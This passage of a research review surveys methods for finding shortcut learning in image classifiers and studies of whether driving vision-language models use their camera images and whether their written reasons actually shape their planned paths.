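However, SpRAy also exposed two links that Delzer and Bender had not planned. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and in their small sample the bar appeared in only one class. In the hair-colour data, SpRAy grouped the faces by background colour. These two findings are better evidence than the planned tests that SpRAy can reveal unsuspected shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature, so they could not measure how much the classifiers relied on it.

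A more recent grouping method is less open-ended but gives more specific results. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares the maps of three networks: the audited network, a network that predicts the suspected attribute, such as gender, and a network trained on balanced data for the original task. The method looks for regions that are important in both the audited network's map and the attribute network's map, after subtracting what the balanced network's map can account for.

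The method found one group of faces in which the classifier got the hair colour wrong for nine of the ten most typical images. Nine of the ten faces were male and eight were blond. Across datasets, the fifth of images that the method rated riskiest contained well over a fifth of the errors. But to use it, an auditor must already suspect the attribute and have balanced data, so the method only finds where a suspected shortcut has an effect.

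### Searching for groups of errors

A slice is a set of inputs that share some property. *Slice discovery* starts from a model's errors and tries to find slices with a high error rate, without choosing the property in advance. For the cone detector, the useful slice would be workers without cones.

One method, DOMINO, converts each image into numbers with CLIP, the encoder trained on images and captions. It then groups images that are similar in content and in the kind of error they produce, and uses CLIP to find a text description for each group. FACTS works similarly, but first trains the network in a way that makes it rely more heavily on simple features, which makes the groups easier to separate. Bias-to-Text has software write captions for the images, and gives each keyword k a score:

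score(k) = similarity(k, wrongly classified images) − similarity(k, correctly classified images)

The highest-scoring keywords describe what the errors have in common, so they are suited to finding a shortcut that causes errors when a feature is present. But the cone detector misses workers when cones are absent, so "cones" would be near the bottom of the list, and an engineer who read only the top might not see it.

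*ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Grad-CAM improves slice discovery. The researchers used Grad-CAM maps to hide the parts of each image that had little influence on the classifier, then ran slice discovery on what remained. For each discovered slice, they measured what share of its top ten images belonged to the true slice.

Grad-CAM raised that share for Bias-to-Text from 92 to 97 per cent on birds pasted onto land or water, and from 64 to 70 per cent on faces. It raised the share for FACTS by 4 to 6 percentage points on three versions of a harder dataset, NICO++. FACTS already scored 100 per cent on the birds and faces. DOMINO gained at most 3 points and remained at about 25 per cent on NICO++.

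This is modest evidence for saliency maps, since they added useful information without anyone naming the shortcut. Marani and colleagues point out that their method will miss signals with no particular location, such as noise or differences between cameras. Slice discovery also needs labelled images on which the model goes wrong, so if nobody has recorded a worker without cones, it has no such errors to group.

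### Kerbs and trash cans as evidence of a car

*Patch Shortcuts*, by Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, describes a search for unknown shortcuts in street scenes. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on A2D2, a collection of driving recordings from Audi, to decide whether an image contained a car. The network was right 97.5 per cent of the time. They treated it as a black box, looking only at its answers.

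To find candidates, they trained a second network, a BagNet, on the same images. A BagNet scores each small patch separately and averages the scores, so each patch's exact contribution is known. They took the 1 per cent of patches that the BagNet rated as the strongest evidence for a car, then used A2D2's human-made pixel labels to discard those that contained part of a car. The remaining patches included kerbs, trash cans and pieces of buildings, mostly from the sides of the road.

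They then pasted each patch at 198 positions in the image it came from and ran the ResNet-50 on the results. The share of these car-free images that it wrongly classified as "car" rose from 10 to 20 per cent.

Pasting anything into an image can confuse a network, so the experiment included controls. A patch from the list changed the answer to "car" in about 21 of the 198 positions on average, compared with 12 for a randomly chosen patch without a car. Scrambling the pixels of the listed patches, or replacing them with their average colour, reduced the figure to between 5 and 8. So the content of the patches mattered, though random patches also produced roughly half the effect.

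The search found the kerb shortcut without anyone having to suspect it first, which makes this a real discovery in driving data. However, the task was much simpler than detecting and locating every road user, and the search can only find shortcuts that fit inside a small patch. The search also depends on two different networks learning the same shortcuts from the same data.

### Finding a shortcut that causes no errors in the data

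In *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024) look for shortcuts in a classifier's weights, so they don't need images it fails on. Their method, BEE, uses an encoder such as CLIP, which represents images and words in the same way. They add one layer of class weights to the encoder and start each class's weights at the encoder's representation of its name, such as "fire truck". Training on images moves the weights, and BEE checks which other words they have moved towards.

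The candidate words come from automatic captions of the training images. A language model and a dictionary database remove words that describe any of the classes themselves. For each remaining concept c, the score for class k is

score = w_k · c − (the lowest value of w_j · c over all classes j)

where w_k is the class's weights after training. A high score means that the concept is close to this class and far from at least one other.

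For fire trucks in ImageNet, one of the concepts was firemen. To test its effect, Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. A fine-tuned CLIP classifier recognised the bird in all of the first set but in only 5.3 per cent of the second. It labelled 93.4 per cent of the second set as fire trucks, although the prompt did not mention one. In another test, the pictures showed a man reading a newspaper with a Mexican hairless dog on his lap, and the classifier labelled 36.6 per cent of them "crossword".

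The generator drew new pictures for each prompt, so the two sets differ in more than the added concept. For example, the dog on the man's lap is probably smaller in the frame. Erasing the firemen from the same pictures would have been a cleaner test. Still, BEE found these links although nobody had suspected them and the data had no counterexamples. BEE is limited by its list of words, since a caption might mention firemen or cones but not a trace left by a lens. It also needs a perception model that shares a representation with text, which an ordinary object detector doesn't.

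### Letting software propose the edit

The counterfactual tests described so far need a person to decide what to change. Image generators can instead start from a real scene and search for the smallest edit that switches the model's output, for example from "stop" to "go". It is reassuring if the edit turns a red light green, but if it only changes the colour of a building, the model has probably learned a shortcut.

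Three related projects apply this to driving scenes. STEEX, from 2022, keeps the layout of the scene fixed and changes the appearance of regions such as the road, the cars or the traffic lights. OCTET, from 2023, represents objects separately, so it can also move them. GIFT, from 2024, collects many such edits and uses a vision-language model to describe each one in words. A language model then proposes general rules about what the driving model responds to. Because these rules could be plausible but wrong, GIFT tests each one by editing more images.

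An edit that switches the model's output is direct evidence about the model, unlike a saliency map. But the generator can only make the kinds of change it has learned. If cones and workers nearly always appear together in its training recordings, it might erase both at once, and the edit would not show which one affected the output.

The repair method that did best in Delzer and Bender's comparison also needs a teacher to look at each edited image and decide whether the right answer has changed. If it hasn't, the classifier responded to something irrelevant. Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on balanced data, as the teacher. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut could instead use a person, who only has to recognise a smile or a tumour correctly.

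### Looking at internal features

Other methods are meant to show what a network's internal features respond to. *Feature visualisation* searches for an image that activates a feature or class as strongly as possible. If the resulting image for "road worker" contained mainly orange cones, an engineer would have good reason to test for that shortcut.

Early images of this kind were often too abstract to interpret. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to produce images that look like photographs, and adjusts the words of the prompt until the images strongly activate the chosen class. A vision-language model then reads captions of the images and writes a report on possible biases. The method needs no training data or labels, so it could suit an outside auditor. The report may still describe a pattern that came from the image generator, so an engineer would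 have to test each reported bias.

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Robert Geirhos and colleagues questioned the reliability of feature visualisation. They built networks that behave normally on ordinary photographs but whose feature visualisations show whatever picture the designers choose. They also found that unmodified networks process feature visualisations quite differently from natural images. A picture that strongly activates a feature may therefore reveal little about what activates it on the road.

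*Sparse autoencoders* work with a network's activity on real images or text. A single internal number often responds to several unrelated things, such as stripes and faces. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity h as a longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero for any one input, and then reconstructs h from z. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|z_i|

where ĥ is the reconstruction. The first part penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features at once. If it works well, each z_i represents one recognisable thing. An engineer could look through the features that most raise the score for "road worker" and find one for cones, without having thought of cones beforehand.

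Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues tested the practical benefit of sparse autoencoders on language models in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The autoencoders at first seemed promising for identifying spurious correlations, but simpler methods achieved similar results. The finding concerns text, so it doesn't settle how well autoencoders would work on road scenes. But it does show why finding a shortcut isn't enough to recommend a method, since a simpler one might have found it too.

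### What the impossibility theorems prove

Some limits of saliency methods are mathematical. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues consider methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the credits it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and a reference output, such as the average. It is *linear* if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, which Kernel SHAP estimates, have both properties.

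Suppose a detector's score depends on only one feature, how much of the image cones cover. The score is 0.8 for this image and 0.5 on average, so completeness requires the feature's credit to be 0.3. But removing a few cones might lower the score, raise it, or leave it unchanged, depending on the shape of the curve near this image. In all three cases, the curve can pass through 0.8 and average 0.5, so the feature gets the same credit. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because each feature's function can vary in the same way.

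Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for some questions about how a model responds to changes, including whether it relies on a spurious feature, any test based only on such credits can do no better than guessing in the worst case. If a test correctly flags 80 per cent of the models that respond to a feature, it will wrongly flag some models that don't respond to it at least 80 per cent of the time.

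The proof assumes that the model could be almost any function, including ones that bend sharply near the input while keeping the same average. Neural networks are flexible enough to do this, but the theorem doesn't show how often trained detectors do. It also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, whose values don't add up to the score. Like the cone curves, the two invented networks in the Kernel SHAP example had identical credits but behaved differently, since hiding the background changed only one network's score.

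Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a specific question about the model, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. For the cone detector, this means comparing its scores with and without cones, but a person or another method must first suggest cones as a possible shortcut.

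## Whether a driving model's stated reasons rest on what its cameras see

The reasons a driving VLA writes out might help engineers choose which shortcut to test. If the model slows down with a worker in plain view but its text mentions only cones, an engineer can start by erasing the cones from the images and checking whether the model still slows down. But the text helps only if it depends on the camera images, and a language model can write a convincing account of a road scene without any images.

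### The case for readable reasons

Xie, Kong and colleagues report in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) that many developers expect explanations in ordinary language to make driving systems more transparent and increase people's confidence in them. (VLM stands for vision-language model.) In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026), Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar write that when safety is at stake, the reason for a decision often matters as much as the decision.

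An engineer could search a driving model's stated reasons from a million drives for "flooded lane", which is much harder to do with a network's internal numbers. A passenger whose car stops on an empty street could read that the car is waiting for an ambulance. Stated reasons could also have helped investigators with the Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke. A line like "light smoke, lane clear" would have suggested that the car detected the smoke and kept going, while no mention of smoke would have pointed to a perception error.

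The language model also has general knowledge from its training on text. It has probably processed many descriptions of burning vehicles, even if the driving recordings contain none, so it may handle scenes in which an ordinary detector would fail. But the same knowledge lets it give sensible answers without using the image.

### How a model can answer without the image

Most open vision-language models have three parts, which Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A projector converts those lists into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question as one sequence, and calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that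 could come next:

P(next word | image, question, text so far)

A driving model that states its reasons in text repeatedly calculates a likely next word and adds it. This procedure doesn't require the answer to depend on the image. If the question is "Why should the car slow down near these cones?", then "because workers may be present" is a likely answer whatever the image shows.

A bias learned from the training answers can also outweigh the evidence in the image. Suppose a model has to say whether another car is going straight or turning, and "straight" is right for 80 per cent of the training questions. That adds log-odds of ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 in favour of "straight". The image shows a faint indicator light, which is three times as common on turning cars as on cars going straight, so it adds ln 3 = 1.10 in favour of "turning". The total still favours "straight", so the model gives the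 same answer with the light on, with the light off and with a black image, and it is right 80 per cent of the time.

### The same questions with and without images

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark called DriveBench to measure how much models use the image. It has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs about what is on the road, what will happen next and what the car should do. The frames come in 17 settings: undamaged, 15 kinds of damage such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and completely black. Xie and colleagues tested 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the only proprietary one, and two of the open models had been fine-tuned for driving.

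For seven of the models, the table gives the share of multiple-choice questions each answered correctly. The perception questions, such as whether a particular car is turning, have three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The behaviour questions, about what the car carrying the cameras will do, have four options.

| Model | Perception, with image | Perception, black image | Behaviour, with image | Behaviour, black image |
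|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |

On the perception questions, four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a real one, and far better than guessing. The other three lost at least 20 percentage points, so they did use the images. Two of those fell below the guessing rate, possibly because they sometimes declined to answer, which is the right response to a black image but counts as an error. The behaviour questions are less informative. GPT-4o did no better than guessing even with the real image, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. With undamaged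 images, people scored 93.3 per cent on perception and 69.5 per cent on behaviour.

Xie and colleagues found that models could use the wording of the perception questions to guess how an object was moving, because each question names a camera and gives the object's coordinates in the image. The researchers also gave priority to questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, to avoid ones that nobody could answer from a single frame. This may have favored questions that can be answered without the image, since GPT-4o could have guessed some of its answers from the text.

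Earlier tests had hidden the problem. DriveBench takes its questions from an older dataset, DriveLM, in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of the behaviour questions, so a model that always gave this answer would have seemed quite capable. Xie and colleagues made the answers more balanced, which is partly why the behaviour scores in the table are so low.

Weak scoring also made it harder to tell whether answers rested on the images. Some common measures for open-ended answers, such as ROUGE, count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. They gave misleadingly high scores to one of the driving-specific models, which had learned the expected format. Xie and colleagues mainly used GPT-3.5, a language model, to grade answers out of 100 against detailed criteria. Even with this method, GPT-4o's planning answers scored 75.8 with images and 73.2 without. Advice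 such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any road, so a grader can easily approve it. The researchers found that the grader distinguished good answers from bad ones better when it also received the question and details of the scene.

Some open-ended answers did depend on the images. The largest open model, Qwen2-VL with 72 billion parameters, scored 49.4 on questions about what other road users would do next, but 5.6 when the images were black.

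LLaVA-1.5 shows that a model can detect something in an image without using it. When asked directly, its two versions correctly identified weather effects or blur in 62 to 80 per cent of cases. But when asked about driving, LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" however the images were corrupted.

### Changing the weather and the wording

Gangisetty and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images. The models often still gave confident driving advice when shown a blank image, though they sometimes refused to answer.

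Even with images, models with similar scores could behave very differently. On questions about bad weather, PaliGemma and SmolVLM both scored 66.7 per cent. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the right answer was "yes" or "no". SmolVLM was right on 85.8 per cent of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 43.8 per cent of those whose answer was "yes", so it would miss more than half of the hazards and precautions the questions asked about.

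In a counterfactual test, Gangisetty and colleagues added fog, rain or snow to images of clear days without changing the rest of the scene. The share of answers that changed ranged from 13 per cent for Moondream to 39 per cent for PaliGemma. These rates, which they regard as low, are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers should have changed. Fog should affect whether the driver needs headlights, but not whether there is a traffic light. A model that changed its answers at random would also seem sensitive to the weather. LLaVA-OneVision changed its answers less often than PaliGemma but was more accurate overall, at 78.3 per cent.

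The wording tests are easier to interpret. When the researchers rephrased the weather questions without changing their meaning, the models kept the same answer 79 to 87 per cent of the time. When they inserted a "not", which reverses the right answer, five of the six models scored between 37 and 52 per cent, no better than chance. Qwen2.5-VL scored 73 per cent, so not all small models are equally weak here.

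On a further set of questions about where other road users were, what they would do and how the car should respond, four models scored between 69 and 72 per cent. Their separate scores for "yes" and "no" questions imply that "no" was the right answer about three quarters of the time, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 75 per cent. Only Qwen2.5-VL, at 78.8 per cent, did better than that.

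### Answering when the evidence is missing

A black image is an extreme test, since a camera on the road more often shows part of what a model needs. A single frame may show a car clearly but not whether it is moving. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether models detect such gaps. Each question in their benchmark, DriveAnswer, comes with two sets of images. The fact in question is the same for both, but only one set contains enough evidence to answer. The other leaves out something essential, such as the earlier frames that show motion, so the model should decline to answer.

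The table gives the results for 2,830 such pairs.

| Model | Correct answer with enough evidence | Declined without enough evidence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.3% | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.4% | 44.1% | 13.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.6% | 41.0% | 14.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.5% | 29.3% | 8.6% |

The models answered without enough evidence in 30 to 71 per cent of cases. Qwen3-VL both answered correctly with enough evidence and declined to answer without it in only 17 per cent of pairs, compared with about 27 per cent if the two were unrelated. This suggests that whether it answered depended more on the type of question than on the evidence. On questions about motion, it answered 83 per cent correctly when it had enough evidence, but it both answered correctly and declined when the evidence was missing in only 1 per cent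 of pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models to mark the objects that an answer depended on. Qwen3-VL marked every necessary object for 52 per cent of the motion questions, so it could often find the right car and still fail to recognise that the images did not show whether the car was moving. Gemma-4, the best model overall, marked all the evidence and responded correctly to both sets of images for only 21.6 per cent of questions.

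Training on similar pairs greatly increased the share of pairs handled correctly, to 81 per cent for Gemma-4 and 83 per cent for Qwen3-VL, and cut unsupported answers to below 2 per cent. The test used different scenes but the same dataset and method of removing evidence, so the models may partly have learned to recognise signs of that method.

### Whether newer models do better

Some newer open models clearly use the images. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 4 to 10 billion parameters, including a version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo, on images with added glare, fog, blur or lens smears. On questions about the number, type and position of objects, glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 42.1 to 29.5 per cent and that of Alpamayo from 50.0 to 45.1 per cent. Accuracy could not have fallen like this if the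 models had answered from the text alone.

The same damage hardly changed accuracy on questions from French driving theory tests. These questions also test knowledge of driving, so a model may need less detail from the image. DriveFusionQA, a small model fine-tuned for driving, did slightly better on the object questions when the images were damaged.

The models' confidence was a poor predictor of their errors. In the glare test, the average gap between Qwen3.5's confidence and its accuracy widened from 49.5 to 63.4 percentage points, so its confidence seems to have barely fallen as its answers got worse. Mammen and colleagues conclude that steady accuracy does not show that a model can judge whether the image supports its answer.

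GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the four 2026 studies of how models answer driving questions tested only open models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, so these results do not show how the best proprietary models of late 2026 would perform. Small models are still more relevant for many cars, because on-board computers cannot run the largest models.

### Missing from the network, or present but unused

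If a model gives the wrong answer about a pedestrian, its vision encoder may have lost the information about the pedestrian, or that information may have reached the end of the network without affecting the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues distinguish these cases with *linear probes*, which are classifiers trained on a network's internal numbers, like the classifier used in concept activation.

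They used the CARLA simulator to make sets of images that differ in only one respect: whether an object is present, how many there are, where it is or which way it faces. They placed the object 5 to 50 metres away and trained a separate probe for each layer and distance. If a probe reliably separates images with a pedestrian from images without one, the layer contains that information in a form that is easy to read out.

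In all five models studied, each with fewer than 4 billion parameters, probes detected nearby pedestrians and traffic barrels almost perfectly from the middle of the vision encoder onwards. The probes did worse at 30 metres and beyond, where a pedestrian is about 49 by 92 pixels in a high-definition image. The gap between near and far objects arose in the encoder, so a better language model could make up for only part of it.

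The results were different for a truck with one indicator on. Probes that used an average over the whole image could hardly distinguish left from right anywhere in the encoder. In the middle layers of the language model, their accuracy at short distances rose from about 55 to 95 per cent. The encoder had kept enough of the image's layout for the language model to compute which side the indicator was on, but from 20 metres away too little of that layout survived.

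Theodoridis and colleagues call a wrong answer a *perceptual failure* when the information needed does not reach the model's last layer in readable form, and a *cognitive failure* when it does. For the truck at 5 metres, a probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 was nearly perfect, while the model's own answers were close to guessing. A better camera or encoder would not fix this cognitive failure, but training that connects the information to the right words might. DriveFusionQA showed much the same patterns as the general models, so fine-tuning for driving had not removed the problem.

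A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also shifted the models' internal numbers along the directions that the probes had learned. When they shifted one model's numbers towards "no person", its description of a picture of someone crossing a rural road left out the person but otherwise stayed largely accurate. The method did not work for a pedestrian's or cyclist's direction of travel, which the probes had also detected poorly. The main experiments used simulated images, though probes for the presence and number of pedestrians also worked fairly well on real ones.

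### Writing about what might have happened

Some developers train driving models to write about alternatives before deciding, for example "if the pedestrian had waited for the signal, there would have been no collision". They hope this *counterfactual reasoning* will teach the models what causes accidents. Unlike a counterfactual test, it changes only the text the model writes.

Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, fine-tuned five small open models on 6,661 dashcam videos to choose between stopping, slowing down and keeping speed. They trained two versions of each model, only one of which wrote a what-if question and answer before deciding. The version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that wrote what-ifs chose to stop in 45.7 per cent of the cases where stopping was necessary, compared with 21.7 per cent for the other version. But it also wrongly chose to stop or slow down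 in 69 per cent of videos of normal driving, compared with 25 per cent. Its accuracy across the whole test set was slightly lower, at about 43 per cent compared with 45 per cent.

It had not become better at recognising accidents either. It correctly reported an accident in 75.6 per cent of the accident videos, up from 60.9 per cent, but it was wrong about 67.4 per cent of the videos without one, up from 50.6 per cent. The effect was much like lowering a detector's threshold. A larger language model wrote the training labels, and 14 of the 100 that people checked had serious errors. However, the shift towards caution also appeared in the checked videos.

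Oh and Lee then used a kind of saliency map to see whether the what-ifs made the model focus more on the object that caused the accident. When they asked Qwen2.5-VL what the car should do, the overlap between the highlighted area and that object rose only from 17.4 to 17.5 per cent. Such maps can mislead, so their second experiment is better evidence. They removed either the cause of the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background from the video frames before the collision. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was removed. Qwen2.5-VL with what-ifs changed its decision in 52 per cent of videos without the cause, 55 per cent without an irrelevant object and 52 per cent without a patch of background.

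A model that changes its decision half the time when a patch of background is removed is unstable, and this instability could hide a modest effect of the real cause. InternVL2-2B changed its decision slightly more often when the cause was removed (45 per cent of videos) than after the other two edits (40 and 42 per cent). The edits also cannot show whether a model missed the cause or detected it but did not use it. Probes could help distinguish these cases. If a probe can detect the pedestrian in the model's last layer, but removing the pedestrian affects the decision no more than removing a parked car, the model has the information but is not using it.

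## Whether the stated reasons determine what the car does

A driving VLA's stated reason may agree with its planned path without having influenced it, even though the model usually writes the reason first. The model may have produced both from the same camera images, in which case it would have planned the same path with a different text.

### How the text can reach the path

Driving VLAs differ in how they connect the text to the path. AutoVLA generates both as one sequence. It picks each step of the path from a fixed list of small movements, based on everything earlier in the sequence, including the text. In Alpamayo, a separate component generates the path using the language model's internal numbers for the images and the text. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into a list of numbers, from which another component generates the path. In OmniDrive,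 the component that plans the path doesn't receive the written reasoning.

AutoVLA, Alpamayo and ORION all generate text c from a context x, which includes the images, the car's recent motion and any navigation instructions. They then generate a path a with probability

P(a | c, x)

The text can therefore affect the path, but so can everything that produced the text. If a model learns during training to ignore the text c, P(a | c, x) is the same for every text. The text and the path a would still usually agree, because the context x is a confounder that affects both, like the roadworks that bring both cones and workers.

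Text can still help as an intermediate step, as writing out a sum helps with arithmetic. But the model generates the text from x alone, so the text can't add information about the road that isn't already in x.

### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested whether planners need written reasoning. Their dataset, DriveMind, has about 50,000 scenes from real drives. For each scene, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received the images, labels for the road and its users, and the path the human driver then took, and wrote a reason for that path. The researchers then trained versions of the same model with and without the reasons, the images, and text inputs they call priors, which are the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal.

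Removing the reasons made little difference to the planning scores, but removing the priors lowered them sharply. A version with priors but no images or reasons did at least as well as the full version, much as Ego-MLP had without cameras. Song and colleagues therefore proposed the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, that current training produces written reasoning as a by-product, while the path depends mainly on the priors.

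The experiment shows that a planner can score well without written reasons. A planner that does write them may still use them, since it could follow its text closely and get the same score. GPT-4.1 was also given the driver's path, so the reasons it wrote for training contained clues to the right answer, which should have made the planner more likely to follow them.

### Editing the reasons

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) from the South Korean university KAIST tested fixed models directly by changing only the text. They tested AutoVLA, ORION and two 10-billion-parameter versions of Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5.

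The model first writes its reason and plans a path. The researchers then replace the reason with an edited version and have the model plan again with the same images and random seed. They measure the average distance between the two paths. Two of the edits remove the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. Three others change the decision by having a language model rewrite it (so "nudge left" might become "nudge right"), contradicting it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene.

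Rewording a sentence can shift the path slightly even if the meaning stays the same. For each scene, the researchers therefore subtract the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect = (shift after the edit) − (shift after a paraphrase)

If a rewritten decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. Finally, the researchers blank the cameras and measure how far the path moves, which gives a scale for judging the effect in each model. The table shows the average effects in metres on two sets of recordings, DriveLM and NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

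| Model and recordings | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision contradicted | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
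| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

Deleting the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing the decision in it. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Deleting Alpamayo-1.5's text hardly mattered, perhaps because the images already contained the same information, but changing the decision consistently moved the path. This was the largest effect of changed content in any model, at 19.46 per cent of Alpamayo-1.5's camera effect.

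Blanking the cameras hides the whole road, so a fifth of that effect is not negligible. The rewritten decision moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.1 metres on average, more than half the width of a typical lane. A small response can also be the right one. If someone replaces "stop for the pedestrian" with "the path is clear", a safe planner should still stop. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) shows the risk of a large response. When researchers swapped the objects named in a robot's reasoning, its success rate fell from 97.3 to 76.5 per cent, although its instructions were still correct.

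In a second experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased from the images an object that the model had given as its reason, then had it write a new reason and plan a path. The erased object never appeared in the new text, which is encouraging because other models answer driving questions without using the images. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but planned almost the same path as before.

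### The same models in a simulator

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a similar contrast between Alpamayo and ORION. They replaced the models' text during drives in the CARLA simulator. They first reinserted each model's own text unchanged, and the path stayed exactly the same, so the replacement procedure itself had no effect.

On an empty road, telling Alpamayo-1.5 that there was a car ahead shortened its planned path over the next two seconds by 0.39 metres. The effect built up, and after 5.9 seconds the car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have. On another road, the model kept getting stuck and writing about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It didn't finish in any of four trials, but finished every time when the researchers replaced its text with an instruction to accelerate. These effects are probably larger than they would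 be on real roads, because Alpamayo was not trained on simulated images and may have relied less on them.

ORION's text agreed with its actions better than Alpamayo's did, but the meaning of the text didn't cause the actions. The researchers took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it throughout a drive. This shortened the planned path in 81.9 per cent of steps, by 0.44 metres on average over all steps. Shuffling the words into nonsense had nearly the same effect, at 81.4 per cent and 0.43 metres. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened the path by 0.85 metres. ORION had apparently learned to respond to particular words regardless of what the text meant.

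### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also took scenes in which the unedited text stated a move to the left or right, and checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance.

These figures depend on what "left" means. The text usually describes movement relative to the lane, while the researchers measured the end of the path relative to the car's starting position and did not describe any correction for the shape of the road. On a bend, the two can disagree. A car that follows a bend of radius R for s metres ends up about

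s² / 2R

to the side of a straight line from where it started. At 10 metres per second, Alpamayo's 6.4-second path covers 64 metres, so even a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres moves its end 2 metres sideways. A car that nudges 1.5 metres left within its lane on a right-hand bend like this ends half a metre to the right.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example from Alpamayo-1.5. The text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and the car did move left relative to the lane's centre, from 0.96 metres right of it to 0.54 metres left. The path still ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, because the lane bent right.

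Bends alone probably don't explain Alpamayo's result. If its paths always followed its text, and bends were as likely to go with the stated direction as against it, about half the paths would appear to match even if every scene had a bend strong enough to hide the manoeuvre. The observed 46 per cent would therefore require strong bends in nearly every scene. The bends should also roughly cancel out across many scenes. With 1.5-metre nudges, paths labelled "left" and "right" should then end about 3 metres apart at the median, but Alpamayo-1.5's ended 0.01 metres apart.

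Some of these paths may have contradicted the text. Others may have nudged around an obstacle and returned to the lane centre within 6.4 seconds, which checking only the endpoint would miss. Measuring the distance from the lane centre along the whole path would help tell these cases apart.

Yu and colleagues compared 150 texts and paths from Alpamayo-1.5, taking the lane into account. They judged 100 of the texts reliable, meaning that each fitted the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and made sense. The path matched the text in 74 of those 100. This result can't replace the 46 per cent figure, because it includes easier statements such as "keep lane" and leaves out unreliable texts. But it suggests that Alpamayo's text describes its path more often than the left-right comparison implies.

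AutoVLA's high score is also not enough to show that its stated decisions determine its path. The path usually matched the stated direction, but changing the stated decision barely moved it. The match may come from the driving instructions AutoVLA receives, since an instruction to turn left could produce both a text about turning left and a left turn.

### Which objects matter

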